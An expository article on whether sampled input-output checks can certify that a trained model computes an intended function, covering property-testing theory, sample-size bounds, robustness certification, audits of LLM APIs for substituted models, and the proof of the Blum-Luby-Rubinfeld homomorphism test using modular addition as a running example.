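# Whether sampled input-output checks can certify that a trained model computes an intended function

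## The question and what a certificate would have to say

Addition modulo a prime p takes two whole numbers a and b, each between 0 and p − 1, and returns the remainder when a + b is divided by p. With p = 113, the pair (100, 20) gives 7. Neural networks can learn this operation from worked examples, so it offers a simple setting in which to ask what a trained model's correct outputs on some inputs imply about its outputs on the rest. Property testing, a branch of theoretical computer science, studies the more general question of when examining a small part of a huge object is enough to distinguish objects that have some property from objects that are far from having it.

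For p = 113, the theory is unnecessary because a computer can quickly try all 113 · 113 = 12,769 pairs. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small transformer (the type of network behind current language models) on 30% of the pairs, about 3,830, and measured its accuracy on the rest. Together, the two sets covered every possible input, so the share of wrong answers could be found by counting.

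Now let p have 60 binary digits. There are at least 2¹¹⁸ pairs, or about 3 × 10³⁵, and a machine that tried a billion billion pairs a second would need more than ten billion years to try them all, so the network's owner can only test a sample. The network would also need a different input format. Nanda and colleagues fed in each number as a list of 113 entries with a single 1 among them. Such a list would be impossibly long for a 60-digit p, so the larger network would read digits instead.

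The transformer of Nanda and colleagues uses ReLU units. Each unit multiplies the values from the previous layer by adjustable numbers called weights, adds the results, and outputs the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. Training adjusts the weights until the network's outputs fit the examples, after which the weights stay fixed.

A trained model is a fixed function, written f. The modular-addition transformer scores every candidate answer, and f(a, b) is the candidate with the highest score. A system that draws its answers at random is a function in this sense only if the random seed is also fixed. The function the model is supposed to compute is the intended function, or target, written g. In the running example, g(a, b) is a + b modulo p.

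### Three possible claims

A certificate for f could make any of these claims, and they differ a good deal in strength:

1. Exact agreement: f equals g on every input.
2. Approximate agreement: f differs from g on at most a fraction ε of the inputs, where ε is a small number chosen in advance.
3. Closeness to a class: some function in a stated class differs from f on at most a fraction ε of the inputs.

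A mathematical proof about a program can establish exact agreement, and for p = 113 so can an exhaustive run. For the 60-bit prime, a single wrong pair makes the claim of exact agreement false, and a sample has practically no chance of including that pair.

Approximate agreement allows many errors when the domain is large. With ε at one in a million, a network could still be wrong on more than 10²⁹ pairs of 60-bit numbers. The claim also doesn't specify where the errors are. A network that fails whenever a = 0 is wrong on roughly one pair in 10¹⁸, which is well within ε, but a user who cares about a = 0 would call it broken.

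Showing that a network is close to a class of functions does not show that it is close to the intended function g. For example, the functions ua + vb modulo 113, with u and v fixed, form a class that includes both addition (u = v = 1) and subtraction (u = 1, v = −1). A network that has learned to subtract is at distance zero from this class, but it agrees with addition only when b = 0, which is one input pair in 113. A certificate for addition must therefore also include a condition that distinguishes addition from the rest of the class.

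The value of the claim also depends on how far a function can be from the class. Goldreich (2016), in *Notes for the first lecture in a course on Property Testing*, gives the example of n-bit strings with an even number of 1s. Deciding exactly whether a string has this property requires reading every bit. But flipping any one bit of a string with an odd number of 1s gives it the property, so every string is within 1/n of the set, and a certificate of closeness would be true of every string.

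### Distance, testers and confidence

"A fraction of the inputs" presupposes that all inputs count equally. Ron (2008), in *Property Testing*, a survey written from the side of learning theory, gives the more general definition. The distance between f and g is the probability that they disagree on an input x drawn from a distribution D:

dist_D(f, g) = Pr[f(x) ≠ g(x)], with x drawn from D.

The usual choice for D is the uniform distribution, under which every input is equally likely and the distance is the share of entries in the table of f that the network gets wrong. A network for p = 113 that errs on a single pair is at distance 1/12,769, or about 0.00008. One that errs only on doublings (a = b), and on all of them, is at distance 113/12,769, or about 0.009. One that has memorised the training pairs and gets everything else wrong is at distance 0.7, although it would pass any check confined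 to the training pairs.

The choice of D can matter more than anything else in the definition. Suppose that half of a deployed network's inputs are doublings and half are uniform random pairs. Under that distribution, the network that errs only on doublings is at distance 0.504 from addition, even though its table has the same 113 wrong entries as before.

The distance from f to a class is the distance to the nearest member. Goldreich calls an object ε-far from a property when this distance exceeds ε, and ε-close otherwise. The network that errs on doublings is therefore 0.005-far from addition and 0.01-close to it under the uniform distribution.

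A tester is a randomised procedure that receives ε, examines f at some inputs, and accepts or rejects. Goldreich and Ron both ask two things of it:

- if f has the property, the tester accepts with probability at least 2/3;
- if f is ε-far from the property, the tester rejects with probability at least 2/3.

Suppose ε = 0.01 and the property is "equals addition modulo 113". The tester must accept a flawless network at least two times in three, and must reject a network with 256 wrong pairs, at distance 0.02, at least as often. It may accept or reject a network with one wrong pair, because neither condition applies.

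Goldreich defends this gap on several grounds. Objects close to the property may be good enough in practice, or we may know beforehand that every object in question either has the property or is far from it. The test may also serve as a fast filter before a slower exact check. How well these defences apply to a trained network depends on its use. Training does not guarantee that a network either has the property or is far from it, and a network at distance 0.001 is an ordinary outcome. Its owner may want a tolerant tester, which must also accept functions close to the property, but Goldreich warns that tolerant testing can be harder.

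A tester has one-sided error if it never rejects a function that has the property. A tester that compares a model's outputs with a correct reference and rejects at the first mismatch has one-sided error. Its rejection proves that the model has a fault, but it may still accept a faulty model with some probability.

The success probability of 2/3 is arbitrary, because repetition raises it. Suppose a tester errs with probability 1/3 and someone runs it eleven times with fresh randomness. With two-sided error, the majority verdict is wrong about 12% of the time. With one-sided error, a single rejection proves that the function lacks the property, and a far function passes all eleven runs with probability (1/3)¹¹, or 1 in 177,147. A test's confidence, written 1 − δ, is the probability of a correct verdict that it guarantees after such repetition. Ron notes that the number of runs needed to reach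 it grows only with the logarithm of 1/δ.

A confidence of 99% means that the procedure would catch any given ε-far function in at least 99 runs out of 100. Only the tester's choice of inputs is random, and f is fixed. The figure does not mean that this particular network is ε-close with probability 99%. That conclusion would require an assumption about which networks training tends to produce, and the theory makes none.

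### What the tester has to work with

Someone has to specify what f should be. One common way is to supply a reference, which is a trusted program or labelling source that returns g(x) for any chosen x. Another is to specify a class of functions, such as the functions ua + vb above, polynomials up to a certain degree, or functions that depend on only a few of their inputs.

The remaining way is a set of consistency relations, equations that link the values of f at a few related inputs. Addition satisfies f(x) + f(y) = f(x + y), where x and y are pairs that add entry by entry. With x = (5, 7) and y = (100, 20), the two outputs should be 12 and 7. The summed pair is (105, 27), and its output should be 19, which equals 12 + 7. Checking this takes three runs of the model and doesn't require knowing what 105 + 27 is modulo 113. Subtraction satisfies the same relation, so relations on their own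 narrow f down to a class at best. Blum, Luby and Rubinfeld built their linearity test on this equation.

Relations are useful when nobody has a trusted way to compute g, or when each reference answer takes an expert's time. They seem needlessly indirect for modular addition, where a reference is one line of code.

Access to f also comes in three kinds. With random examples, the tester receives inputs drawn by chance together with the model's outputs, like an auditor who has only a log of past use. With queries, the tester picks the inputs. Goldreich stresses that this adds a lot even when the tester picks all of them in advance, because the inputs can then depend on one another. The relation above, for example, needs f at x, at y and at x + y. A log of a hundred thousand uniformly random calls to the 60-bit network would almost certainly contain no such triple, whereas a tester with queries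 can construct one. In the third kind, distribution-free testing, the tester may query f anywhere, but the input distribution remains a problem because the tester must measure distance under an unknown distribution from which it can only draw samples.

In *Property Testing of Computational Networks*, Czumaj and Sohler (2025) note that nearly all earlier work on testing functions assumes access to their values. They instead study testers that look up individual weights of a ReLU network. They count a network as far from a target if more than a fraction ε of its description would have to change to bring its function within a fraction δ of the target's values (this δ is unrelated to the δ of confidence). A network that is wrong on many inputs is therefore not far from the target if a small repair would fix it, so a certificate based on this distance is about the network's description as well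 as the function it computes.

### Where the ideas came from

The subject began with ordinary software. *Low Degree Testing over the Reals* (Arora, Bhattacharyya and colleagues, 2022) describes traditional program testing as running a suspect program on a curated set of test cases and checking the results. Around 1990, Manuel Blum and several co-authors looked for methods that came with a guarantee. Blum and Sampath Kannan introduced program checking, in which a second, simpler program checks the first program's answer on a particular input. Blum, Michael Luby and Ronitt Rubinfeld followed with self-testing, which compares a program's output on a random input with its outputs on related inputs. The checking program had to differ from every known way of computing the function and be simpler, since otherwise it might share the original program's faults.

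Goldreich traces property testing to this work. Rubinfeld and Madhu Sudan identified the idea behind the early algebraic tests and called it robust characterisation. A set of relations is a robust characterisation if any function that satisfies most of them is close to a function that satisfies all of them. In the later 1990s Goldreich, Shafi Goldwasser and Dana Ron made property testing a field of its own. They allowed two-sided error and queries that depend on earlier answers, took machine learning theory as their main point of reference, and applied the definitions to graphs as well as functions.

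That step changed the typical object being tested. Early work tested functions defined implicitly by a short program, and a test was efficient if the computation it needed grew modestly with the length of a single input. Later work often dealt with a huge database stored in full, for which reading anything less than the whole was an improvement. A trained network is like the functions in the early work. The 60-bit adder, for example, takes a 120-bit input, but its full table would have 10³⁵ entries and is not stored anywhere.

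Blum and his co-authors had in mind programs whose writers could explain why each line was there, but nobody wrote the algorithm in the modular-addition transformer. Nanda and colleagues recovered it after training by analyzing the weights. The network turns a and b into sines and cosines at five main frequencies and combines them with the trigonometric identities for sums of angles. It then gives each candidate c a score built from terms of the form cos(w(a + b − c)), which peak together when c is the right answer. This account is unusually complete but still approximate, since the five frequencies explain 95% of the variance in the scores.

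*Mechanistic Interpretability of Binary and Ternary Transformers* (2024) cites earlier findings that some networks trained on the same task learn a different algorithm, called "pizza", instead of the "clock" just described, and that one network can run several algorithms in parallel. The algorithm learned for multiplication modulo 113 took longer to explain. According to *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026), it had looked diffuse because researchers were analysing it in a basis suited to addition. A basis suited to multiplication showed that it reduces multiplication to addition through discrete logarithms (the exponents that express each number as a power of a fixed base).

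These are one-layer networks on tasks from introductory number theory. Czumaj and Sohler observe that how even simple feedforward networks compute remains poorly understood, and that this raises serious questions about trusting them. For most trained models, nobody has an explanation to check the outputs against, and the main evidence about what they compute comes from running them.

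## Comparing the model with a reference on random inputs

The simplest check draws random inputs, runs the model on each, and compares its answers with the reference. Suppose f is ε-far from g. Each random input then shows an agreement with probability less than 1 − ε. If the inputs are independent, all m of them agree with probability less than (1 − ε)^m, which is at most e^(−εm). An unbroken run of m agreements therefore certifies that f is ε-close to g, at confidence 1 − δ, as soon as (1 − ε)^m ≤ δ. Solving for m gives

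m ≥ ln(1/δ) / ln(1/(1 − ε)) ≈ ln(1/δ)/ε.

| ε | 95% confidence | 99% confidence | 99.9% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 459 | 688 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,603 | 6,905 |
| one in a million | 2,995,731 | 4,605,168 | 6,907,752 |

If the network for p = 113 answers 299 random pairs correctly, its owner can claim with 95% confidence that it gets at most 1% of the 12,769 pairs wrong, which is 127 pairs. For the 60-bit network, 299 correct answers give the same 1% bound, because the formula doesn't depend on the size of the domain or how the network is built.

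Reducing ε requires many more samples than raising the confidence level does. The 60-bit network that fails only when a = 0 is wrong on about one pair in 10¹⁸, so the tester would need about 3 × 10¹⁸ samples to catch it. At a million answers a second, that would take tens of thousands of years, so some methods estimate such rare failures from the weights instead.

### Why order 1/ε samples are necessary

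No other way of analyzing the same random examples does much better. Let h be a function that equals g except on a set S of inputs with total probability just above ε. The tester has to accept g and reject h. But m random inputs all miss S with probability about (1 − ε)^m, and when they do, g and h produce identical data.

A tester with one-sided error always accepts g, so it also accepts h whenever the sample misses S. This happens with probability (1 − ε)^m, which must be at most δ. That is the condition above, so 299 samples is the exact minimum for ε = 1% at 95% confidence. A tester that may wrongly reject g with probability up to δ needs fewer samples. It accepts h with probability at least (1 − ε)^m − δ, which must also be at most δ, so it needs about 230 samples.

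A tester that chooses its own inputs could pick them from S if it knew where S was. But if S is a random set, m chosen inputs include a member of S with probability at most about mε, so the tester still needs on the order of 1/ε queries unless it knows something about the form that errors take. In the extreme case, S is a single input, and finding it requires a nearly exhaustive search.

### When some answers are wrong

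A test that allows no errors often rejects good networks. A network at distance 0.1% from the reference passes all 299 comparisons only 74% of the time, and one at 0.5% only 22% of the time, although both are well within the 1% limit. Fixing the sample size, counting the errors and reporting an interval for the distance is usually more informative.

The exact binomial (Clopper-Pearson) interval does this without approximation. Suppose 3 of 1,000 random pairs are wrong, an observed rate of 0.3%. The upper end of the 95% interval is the distance at which 3 or fewer errors would have probability 2.5%, and the lower end is the distance at which 3 or more would have that probability. The interval runs from 0.06% to 0.87%. Certifying closeness requires only an upper limit, and assigning the whole 5% to that side lowers the limit to 0.77%. With no errors in 299 samples, the same one-sided calculation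 gives an upper limit just under 1%, in line with the table.

The owner can also decide beforehand to tolerate a few errors. Certifying a distance below 1% at 95% confidence takes 473 samples if the plan allows one error and 628 if it allows two. But if the owner runs the 299-sample plan, which allows no errors, and extends the sample to 473 after seeing one error, a network at distance 1% has a 7.6% chance of passing overall, rather than 5%.

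Baluta, Chua and colleagues (2020), in *Scalable Quantitative Verification For Deep Neural Networks*, built PROVERO, a tester that can stop early without this fault. It takes a threshold θ, a margin η and a property that a network may have on a given input. It returns "yes" with probability at least 1 − δ if the share of inputs with the property is at most θ, and "no" with at least that probability if the share exceeds θ + η. If the property is "disagrees with the reference", PROVERO is a tolerant tester.

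The number of samples needed depends on the gap between what the tester must accept and what it must reject. By the formula that Baluta and colleagues use, about 1,400 samples separate networks at distance 0.1% or less from those beyond 1%, at 95% confidence. Separating 0.9% from 1% takes about 280,000. PROVERO therefore tries wide gaps first and halves them only if it has no result yet. It divides δ, the allowed probability of error, among all the rounds so that the total stays within δ. With a threshold θ of 10%, a gap η of 0.1% and δ = 1%, plain estimation needs over 55 million samples. If the true share is 30%, PROVERO returns "no" after 4,246 samples. This advantage disappears when the true share is very close to the threshold.

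### Certificates of robustness

Baluta and colleagues used PROVERO to study adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly so that a classifier changes its answer. They took a single image, limited the size of the alteration, and drew altered images at random to test whether the share that changed the answer was below a threshold such as 0.1%. With η also at 0.1%, a "yes" certifies at 99% confidence that adversarial examples make up at most 0.2% of the altered versions of that image within the limit. Some adversarial examples may still exist, and an attacker searches for them instead of drawing at random.

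The weaker claim is much easier to establish for large networks. PROVERO handled image classifiers with up to about 50 million hidden units, on which ERAN, a tool that tries to prove the complete absence of adversarial examples, ran out of time. Baluta and colleagues also found that, across their networks, the largest alteration for which PROVERO still returned "yes" had an average correlation of 0.86 with the smallest alteration with which a standard attack called PGD succeeded. This supports using PROVERO's measure to compare networks, but it doesn't certify anything about PGD.

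Blohm, Indri and colleagues (2025), in *Probably Approximately Global Robustness Certification*, studied robustness over a distribution of images instead of around a single image. For each sampled image, they recorded the network's confidence in its answer and the distance to the nearest altered image their search found that received a different answer. They proved that if no sampled image has both confidence of at least κ and a distance below ρ, then, with probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of sample, fewer than ε/p_min of all inputs with confidence at least κ have a distance below ρ. The term p_min is a lower bound on how often the network is that confident.

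The main setting (ε = 10⁻⁴, p_min = 0.01, δ = 0.01) gives a limit of 1% and requires 989,534 sampled images. The simple rule would require about 53,000 for a single pair of κ and ρ fixed in advance. With the larger sample, the guarantee holds for all pairs up to a cap on κ, so the user can choose κ and ρ after seeing the data.

This certificate measures only stability and does not use a reference, so a network that gives the same wrong answer throughout a neighbourhood counts as robust there. If the search is an attack such as PGD, the certificate covers only the alterations that the attack can find. Using a formal verification tool instead removes that limitation but takes more computation per image.

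Blohm and colleagues then checked their guarantees against held-back test images. The results were consistent with the guarantee in 211 of 230 trials on 40 networks. In the worst group of trials, the violation rate reached 1.7%, above the 1% limit. Most of the 19 failures came from a few splits of the data. The sampling is the likely cause, because the theorem assumes independent draws from the true distribution, but the experimenters had only a fixed set of validation images, to which they added random noise.

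### Four premises

The sample-size formula multiplies probabilities, so it holds only for independent draws. Suppose the network for p = 113 fails whenever a is 17 or 60, which puts it at distance 1.8%. A tester who draws 299 independent pairs misses the fault with probability 0.5%. A tester who draws 13 values of a and pairs each with 23 values of b also makes 299 comparisons, but misses the fault with probability 79%. When errors are clustered like this, the chance of missing them depends on the number of independent draws rather than the number of comparisons. A test set for a language model has the same weakness if it contains many variants of a few questions.

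The inputs in use must also follow the distribution the tester sampled from. Blohm and colleagues use the total variation distance Λ to correct for a mismatch. Λ is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same event. In a plain comparison with a reference, if the error rate is at most ε on the test distribution, it is at most ε + Λ in use. If half the inputs in use are doublings, Λ is 0.496 and the network that errs on every doubling reaches this limit.

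The correction is larger for the robustness certificate, because the limit becomes (ε + Λ)/(p_min − Λ). In the main setting above, a mismatch of Λ = 0.001 raises the limit from 1% to 12%, and Λ = 0.005 raises it above 100%, which makes it uninformative. An owner rarely knows Λ this precisely, and it can change whenever the users change.

A third premise is that the reference is correct. If it is wrong on a fraction β of the inputs, ε-closeness to the reference implies only (ε + β)-closeness to g. For example, a reference for addition modulo 113 might subtract 113 only when a + b is greater than 113, and so return 113 instead of 0 when the sum is exactly 113. It would be wrong on 112 pairs, or 0.9% of the table. A flawless network would have a 93% chance of disagreeing with it at least once in 299 random comparisons, and whoever investigated would find the bug. But a network that writes its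 answers in digits and learned from this reference's outputs could reproduce the bug, and then no number of comparisons with the reference would reveal it. A second, independently written reference could reveal it, and one is easy to write for modular addition. Independence is harder to get when the labels come from people, because the same people often supplied the training data and the network may have learned their errors.

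The last premise is that nobody used the test inputs to choose the model. A developer who trains 1,000 networks, all at distance 2% from the reference, and tests each on 299 random pairs should expect two or three to match on every pair. Publishing one of those results as a certificate that the distance is at most 1% would be a mistake, even though each test was sound on its own.

If the candidates do not depend on the test inputs, the developer can correct for testing several by dividing δ by their number. Certifying the best of 1,000 at ε = 1% and 95% confidence then takes 986 agreements instead of 299. *Certified Circuits* (2026) reports a similar result for a different problem, certifying which parts of an image classifier belong to the circuit behind a behaviour. Covering 3,840 candidate neurons at once took only about twice as many samples as covering one. Dividing δ does not help if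 the developer trained on the test inputs, since a network can memorise 986 answers as easily as 299. The test then needs fresh inputs, which are easy to obtain for modular addition but expensive when an expert has to label each one.

### Models with random outputs

Language models usually sample their replies at random, so two runs of the same model on the same prompt can differ. A single mismatch with the reference therefore doesn't show that the models differ, and the tester has to compare distributions of replies. Most work on this problem concerns companies that sell access to a model through an API, a service that takes prompts and returns text. These companies can save money by serving a compressed copy of the model or a different model.

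*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) treats the problem as a two-sample test. The auditor sends the same prompts to the API and to a trusted copy of the model, then compares pairs of replies to each prompt by counting the positions where their characters match. If replies from the same source tend to match at more positions than replies from different sources, the distributions differ. The auditor sets the threshold for failing so that an API serving the same model as the trusted copy fails at most 5% of the time. The test's power is the probability that an API serving a different model fails.

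With 25 prompts and ten replies to each, the test had a median power of 77.4% against compressed models and models whose output carried a hidden watermark. Gao and colleagues then audited 31 API endpoints for Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024, with a stricter false-alarm limit of 1%, and flagged 11. Each audit cost less than a dollar. One flagged endpoint differed from Meta's weights about as much as a different model would.

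Passing this test means much less than 299 agreements with a deterministic reference. The 299-sample rule catches every function that is 1%-far, whatever its errors look like, while the 77.4% figure applies to the particular alterations that Gao and colleagues tried. Power was much lower against a copy stored at 16-bit instead of 32-bit precision. The test also misses some differences at any sample size, because its measure can be zero for two different distributions. For example, it can't distinguish a model that replies "yes yes" or "no no" with equal probability from one that replies "yes no" or "no yes" with equal probability, since each word is equally common in each position.

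Other measures can distinguish any two different distributions, but they can need enormous samples. One counts only identical replies, and a small sample may contain none, because a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens (words or word fragments) allows about 10²⁵⁵ different replies of 50 tokens. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) applied the test of Gao and colleagues to unofficial resellers of commercial models and found replies that differed from the official ones, including some from models sold as GPT-5. It cautions that passing the test does not prove a reseller serves the official model, since the test covers only the samples examined.

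Later methods are designed to get more information from each request. In *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025) ask the API for one reply per prompt and generate 100 replies from a trusted copy. They use the trusted copy to score how predictable the words in each reply are, then record where the API's reply ranks. If the two models are the same, the ranks are spread evenly. The test usually detected 4-bit compression better than Gao and colleagues' test did, but neither reliably detected 8-bit versions of two of the three models.

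Zhu and colleagues also traced one alarm from the older test to a provider that left out the space at the start of each reply. The test had worked as designed, since the distributions did differ, but few customers would care about a missing space. Honest providers also differ in sampling temperature (how freely the model departs from its most likely words), repetition penalties and hidden instructions. The auditor therefore needs to decide which differences are acceptable before deciding whether the model is the right one.

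Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026) make that decision part of the test in *API-TAIL*, a company paper. They fit one temperature to the whole batch of replies, count the replies that are still very improbable under the claimed model, and compare the count with the highest threshold needed by any configuration on a list of 16 to 19 legitimate ones. False alarms stayed at or below 6.9% on each of 26 honest endpoints. When they left repetition and similar penalties off the list, the test flagged the model developer's own endpoint in 27% of audits.

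In 13 of 16 settings, Mei and colleagues' method had at least a 69% chance of detecting a provider that swapped 10% of the replies, using 200 requests. On short replies, the two older tests detected none of this partial substitution once Mei and colleagues had adapted them to the same list of legitimate configurations. Their own method did badly when the substitute was the previous release of the same model, served from the developer's platform and giving long replies. Its detection rate there never exceeded 7%, even with 400 requests and a quarter of the replies swapped. Detection is difficult almost entirely because a single random reply is rarely conclusive. If an auditor could recognise every swapped reply, 200 requests would miss a 10% substitution less than once in a billion audits.

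*KBF* (2026) reports the cleanest record so far. It compares a suspect reseller with the official API using probes at the edge of what a model knows. It detected all 155 substitutions tried across 16 endpoints and raised no false alarms in 16 honest controls. Even if those controls were independent random draws from honest resellers, the false-alarm rate could still be as high as 17% at 95% confidence.

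## Checking relations between outputs when there is no reference

A comparison with a reference is possible only if somebody has one. The linearity test of Blum, Luby and Rubinfeld does without it by running the model on three related inputs and checking that the outputs fit together. One round of the test goes as follows:

1. Draw two inputs x and y, independently and uniformly.
2. Run the model on x, on y and on x + y.
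3. Reject if f(x) + f(y) ≠ f(x + y).

The tester repeats this with fresh inputs and accepts if no round fails. The number of rounds depends on ε and the desired confidence.

The test applies to functions between any two finite groups. A group is a set with an operation like addition, in which there is a zero, every element has a negative, and the bracketing of a sum doesn't matter. A function that satisfies the equation for every x and y is a homomorphism. The numbers modulo p form a group, and so do pairs of such numbers, which add entry by entry. Addition modulo p is a homomorphism from the pairs to the numbers, because for x = (a, b) and y = (c, d)

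g(x + y) = (a + c) + (b + d) = (a + b) + (c + d) = g(x) + g(y).

A correct network passes every round, so the test has one-sided error. A failed check proves that f is not a homomorphism, but it doesn't show which of the three outputs is wrong.

Goldreich (2016) points out in *Lecture Notes on Linearity (Group Homomorphism) Testing* that the definition of a homomorphism is a list of three-point equations, one for each pair (x, y). For p = 113 the list has about 163 million entries. The test samples from this list, so any function that isn't a homomorphism has some chance of failing. Showing that a function far from every homomorphism violates a large share of the equations requires a proof.

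### From failed checks to distance

Let q be the failure rate of f, meaning the probability that a random check fails, and let τ be the distance from f to the nearest homomorphism under the uniform distribution. Ben Or, Coppersmith and colleagues (2004), in *Non-Abelian Homomorphism Testing, and Distributions Close to Their Self-Convolutions*, proved for all finite groups that

if q < 2/9, then τ ≤ (3 − √(9 − 24q))/12 ≤ q/2.

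The middle expression is the smaller solution of 3τ − 6τ² = q, and it is close to q/3 for small q. Blum, Luby and Rubinfeld had already published a weaker bound for groups where the order of addition doesn't matter, such as the numbers modulo p.

To plan a test, one uses the contrapositive of the theorem. If f is ε-far from every homomorphism, and ε is at most 9%, then each check fails with probability greater than 3ε − 6ε². One then calculates the number of checks in the same way as for comparisons with a reference.

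| ε | Failure rate above | Rounds for 95% confidence | Runs of the model | Comparisons with a reference instead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 13.5% | 21 | 63 | 59 |
| 1% | 2.94% | 101 | 303 | 299 |
| 0.1% | 0.2994% | 1,000 | 3,000 | 2,995 |

Checking without a reference takes almost no extra runs. One wrong output among the three is enough to break the equation, so three runs in one round catch errors about as often as three comparisons with a reference would. The conclusion is weaker, however, because passing shows only that f is close to some homomorphism, not necessarily the intended one.

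Both methods are also equally likely to reject a good network. A network at distance 0.1% fails about 0.3% of its checks, so it has a 74% chance of passing all 101 rounds, the same as its chance of passing all 299 comparisons.

Warmbrand (2003), in *A Guide to Self-Testing/Correcting Pairs*, gives a version of the original test for modular multiplication that rejects programs at distance 1/16 or more. It takes about 5,050 rounds at 95% confidence, compared with 17 by the later theorem. Part of the difference arises because the older test must also accept any program at distance 1/864 or less, so it has to tolerate some failures.

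At larger distances, the failure rate q no longer reliably indicates the distance τ. Ben Or and colleagues constructed functions for which q is almost exactly 3τ − 6τ², which peaks at 37.5% when τ is 1/4 and then falls. Some functions at distance 5/16 therefore fail only about 35% of their checks. According to Goldreich, the lowest possible failure rate at each distance is still unknown in general.

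### The proof by self-correction

The proof corrects f to get a function φ, then shows that φ is a homomorphism close to f. For an input x and a shift r, call f(x + r) − f(r) the vote of r on x. If f is a homomorphism, every vote on x equals f(x). For any f, let φ(x) be the most common vote on x over all shifts r. The tester never computes φ.

The first step is to show that φ(x) wins by a wide margin at every x, including the inputs where f is wrong. Take two random shifts r and s. Their votes on x agree whenever f passes both of these checks:

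f(r) + f(s − r) = f(s)

f(x + r) + f(s − r) = f(x + s)

Subtracting the first equation from the second gives f(x + r) − f(r) = f(x + s) − f(s). Each equation is an ordinary random check and fails with probability q, so two random votes agree with probability at least 1 − 2q. If q < 2/9, this is more than 5/9. The winning vote's share, m, is at least that probability, so it is a majority. Two votes agree with probability at most m² + (1 − m)², which for a majority share exceeds 5/9 only when m is above 2/3. Therefore, for every x, φ(x) has more than two thirds of the votes.

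Next, φ has to satisfy the equation everywhere. Fix x and y, draw a random r, and consider three votes:

φ(x) = f(x + r) − f(r)

φ(y) = f(r) − f(r − y)

φ(x + y) = f(x + r) − f(r − y)

Each of these equations fails for fewer than a third of the shifts r, so at least one r satisfies all three. For that r, adding the first two equations gives the right-hand side of the third, so φ(x) + φ(y) = φ(x + y). Since r does not appear in this equation, one such r is enough to prove it.

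It remains to show that f and φ rarely differ. A random vote on a random x differs from f(x) exactly when a random check fails, which happens with probability q. At any x where f(x) ≠ φ(x), more than two thirds of the votes differ from f(x). Therefore f and φ differ on at most 3q/2 of the domain.

A second count, which uses the fact that φ is a homomorphism, gives the theorem's sharper bound. Let τ be the share of inputs where f and φ differ. The check must fail if they differ at exactly one of x, y and x + y. Any two of these points are independent, so f differs from φ at x and agrees with it at the other two with probability at least τ − 2τ². There are three such cases, so q ≥ 3τ − 6τ². Large values of τ can also satisfy this inequality, and Ben Or and colleagues rule them out with a further count.

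Goldreich's version of the proof skips the calculation with m² and uses 1 − 2q directly as the share of the winning vote. It's shorter, but it needs q < 1/6 and guarantees only that an ε-far function fails with probability at least ε/2 or 1/6, whichever is smaller. A tester relying on this guarantee would need 598 rounds instead of 101 to detect an ε-far function with 95% confidence when ε = 1%.

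### Why the threshold is 2/9

Don Coppersmith found a function that fails exactly 2/9 of its checks and is far from every homomorphism. Its inputs are the numbers modulo 3ᵏ and its outputs are the numbers modulo 3ᵏ⁻¹. Every input can be written as 3h + d with d equal to −1, 0 or 1, and the function is

f(3h + d) = h.

The function f divides by 3 and rounds to the nearest whole number. With k = 3, the inputs run from 0 to 26. For x = 4 and y = 7, f gives 1 and 2, but f(11) is 4 instead of 1 + 2 = 3. Rounding discards a remainder of 1 from each input, and the two remainders together are large enough to change the answer. The check fails when both remainders are 1 or both are −1, which is 2 of the 9 possible combinations, and passes in the other seven.

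The homomorphisms between these groups are the functions that multiply by a fixed number j. Ben Or and colleagues show that each agrees with f at exactly three inputs, so f's distance from each is 1 − 3/3ᵏ, which is 8/9 for k = 3. For k = 10, f still passes 7/9 of its checks but agrees with each homomorphism at only 3 of 59,049 inputs.

The proof fails for this example at its second step. Voting leaves this f unchanged, and the winning value gets exactly 2/3 of the votes at inputs that are not multiples of 3. With x = y = 1, the first vote fails for shifts of the form 3h + 1, the second for shifts of the form 3h − 1, and the third for multiples of 3. Every shift r has one of these forms, so none can be used to prove the equation.

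A tester who rejects at the first failure will almost certainly reject Coppersmith's function, which would pass 101 rounds about once in 100 billion attempts. The threshold matters to a tester who tolerates some failures and draws a conclusion from the observed failure rate, as is usual with trained networks, which rarely satisfy a relation perfectly. An observed failure rate of 5% still implies closeness to a homomorphism, but the theorem does not cover a rate of 25%.

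The limit can be higher for particular groups. Ben Or and colleagues cite 45/128, or about 35%, for strings of bits added modulo 2. Mittal and Roy (2025), in *A General Framework for Low Soundness Homomorphism Testing*, design different tests for functions that pass much less often. Their general test draws k inputs, usually more than three, from a distribution fitted to the groups, and passes f if some homomorphism matches f's outputs on all k. They also recover an earlier three-query test by Kiwi that covers addition modulo a prime. Whatever the probability that f passes Kiwi's test, some linear function agrees with f on at least that share of the inputs.

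### Why each query has to be uniform

The proof requires each of the three inputs in a check, x, y and x + y, to be uniform on its own, so that with an error rate of τ, each query hits an error with probability exactly τ. The inputs need not be independent, and they aren't, since x and y determine x + y. In a group, the uniformity requirement is met automatically. Rubinfeld and Chronis (2006) note in *Lecture 2* that for any fixed x and any target z, exactly one r gives x + r = z, so x + r is uniform whenever r is.

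Suppose a tester for p = 113 tries to save work by always using y = (1, 0). The check becomes f(x) + f(1, 0) = f(x + (1, 0)), in which two of the three queries are still uniform. A network that is wrong only at (1, 0), one of 12,769 input pairs, now fails every check, or nearly every one. The function a + b² passes every check, because raising a by 1 always raises the output by 1. Yet it agrees with any homomorphism on at most 2 inputs in 113, which is about as far from being a homomorphism as a function can be.

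Real-valued inputs cause the same difficulty. Fleming and Yoshida (2019), in *Distribution-Free Testing of Linear Functions on R^n*, start with inputs drawn from a Gaussian distribution centred on zero. Their votes on an input z have the form f(z − r) + f(r). If r has that distribution, z − r is centred on z, so when z is far from zero, z − r falls where the tester has taken few samples. They therefore divide z by a whole number n large enough that z/n − r is distributed almost like r, take the vote at z/n, and multiply the result by n. This works because an additive function satisfies f(z) = n · f(z/n).

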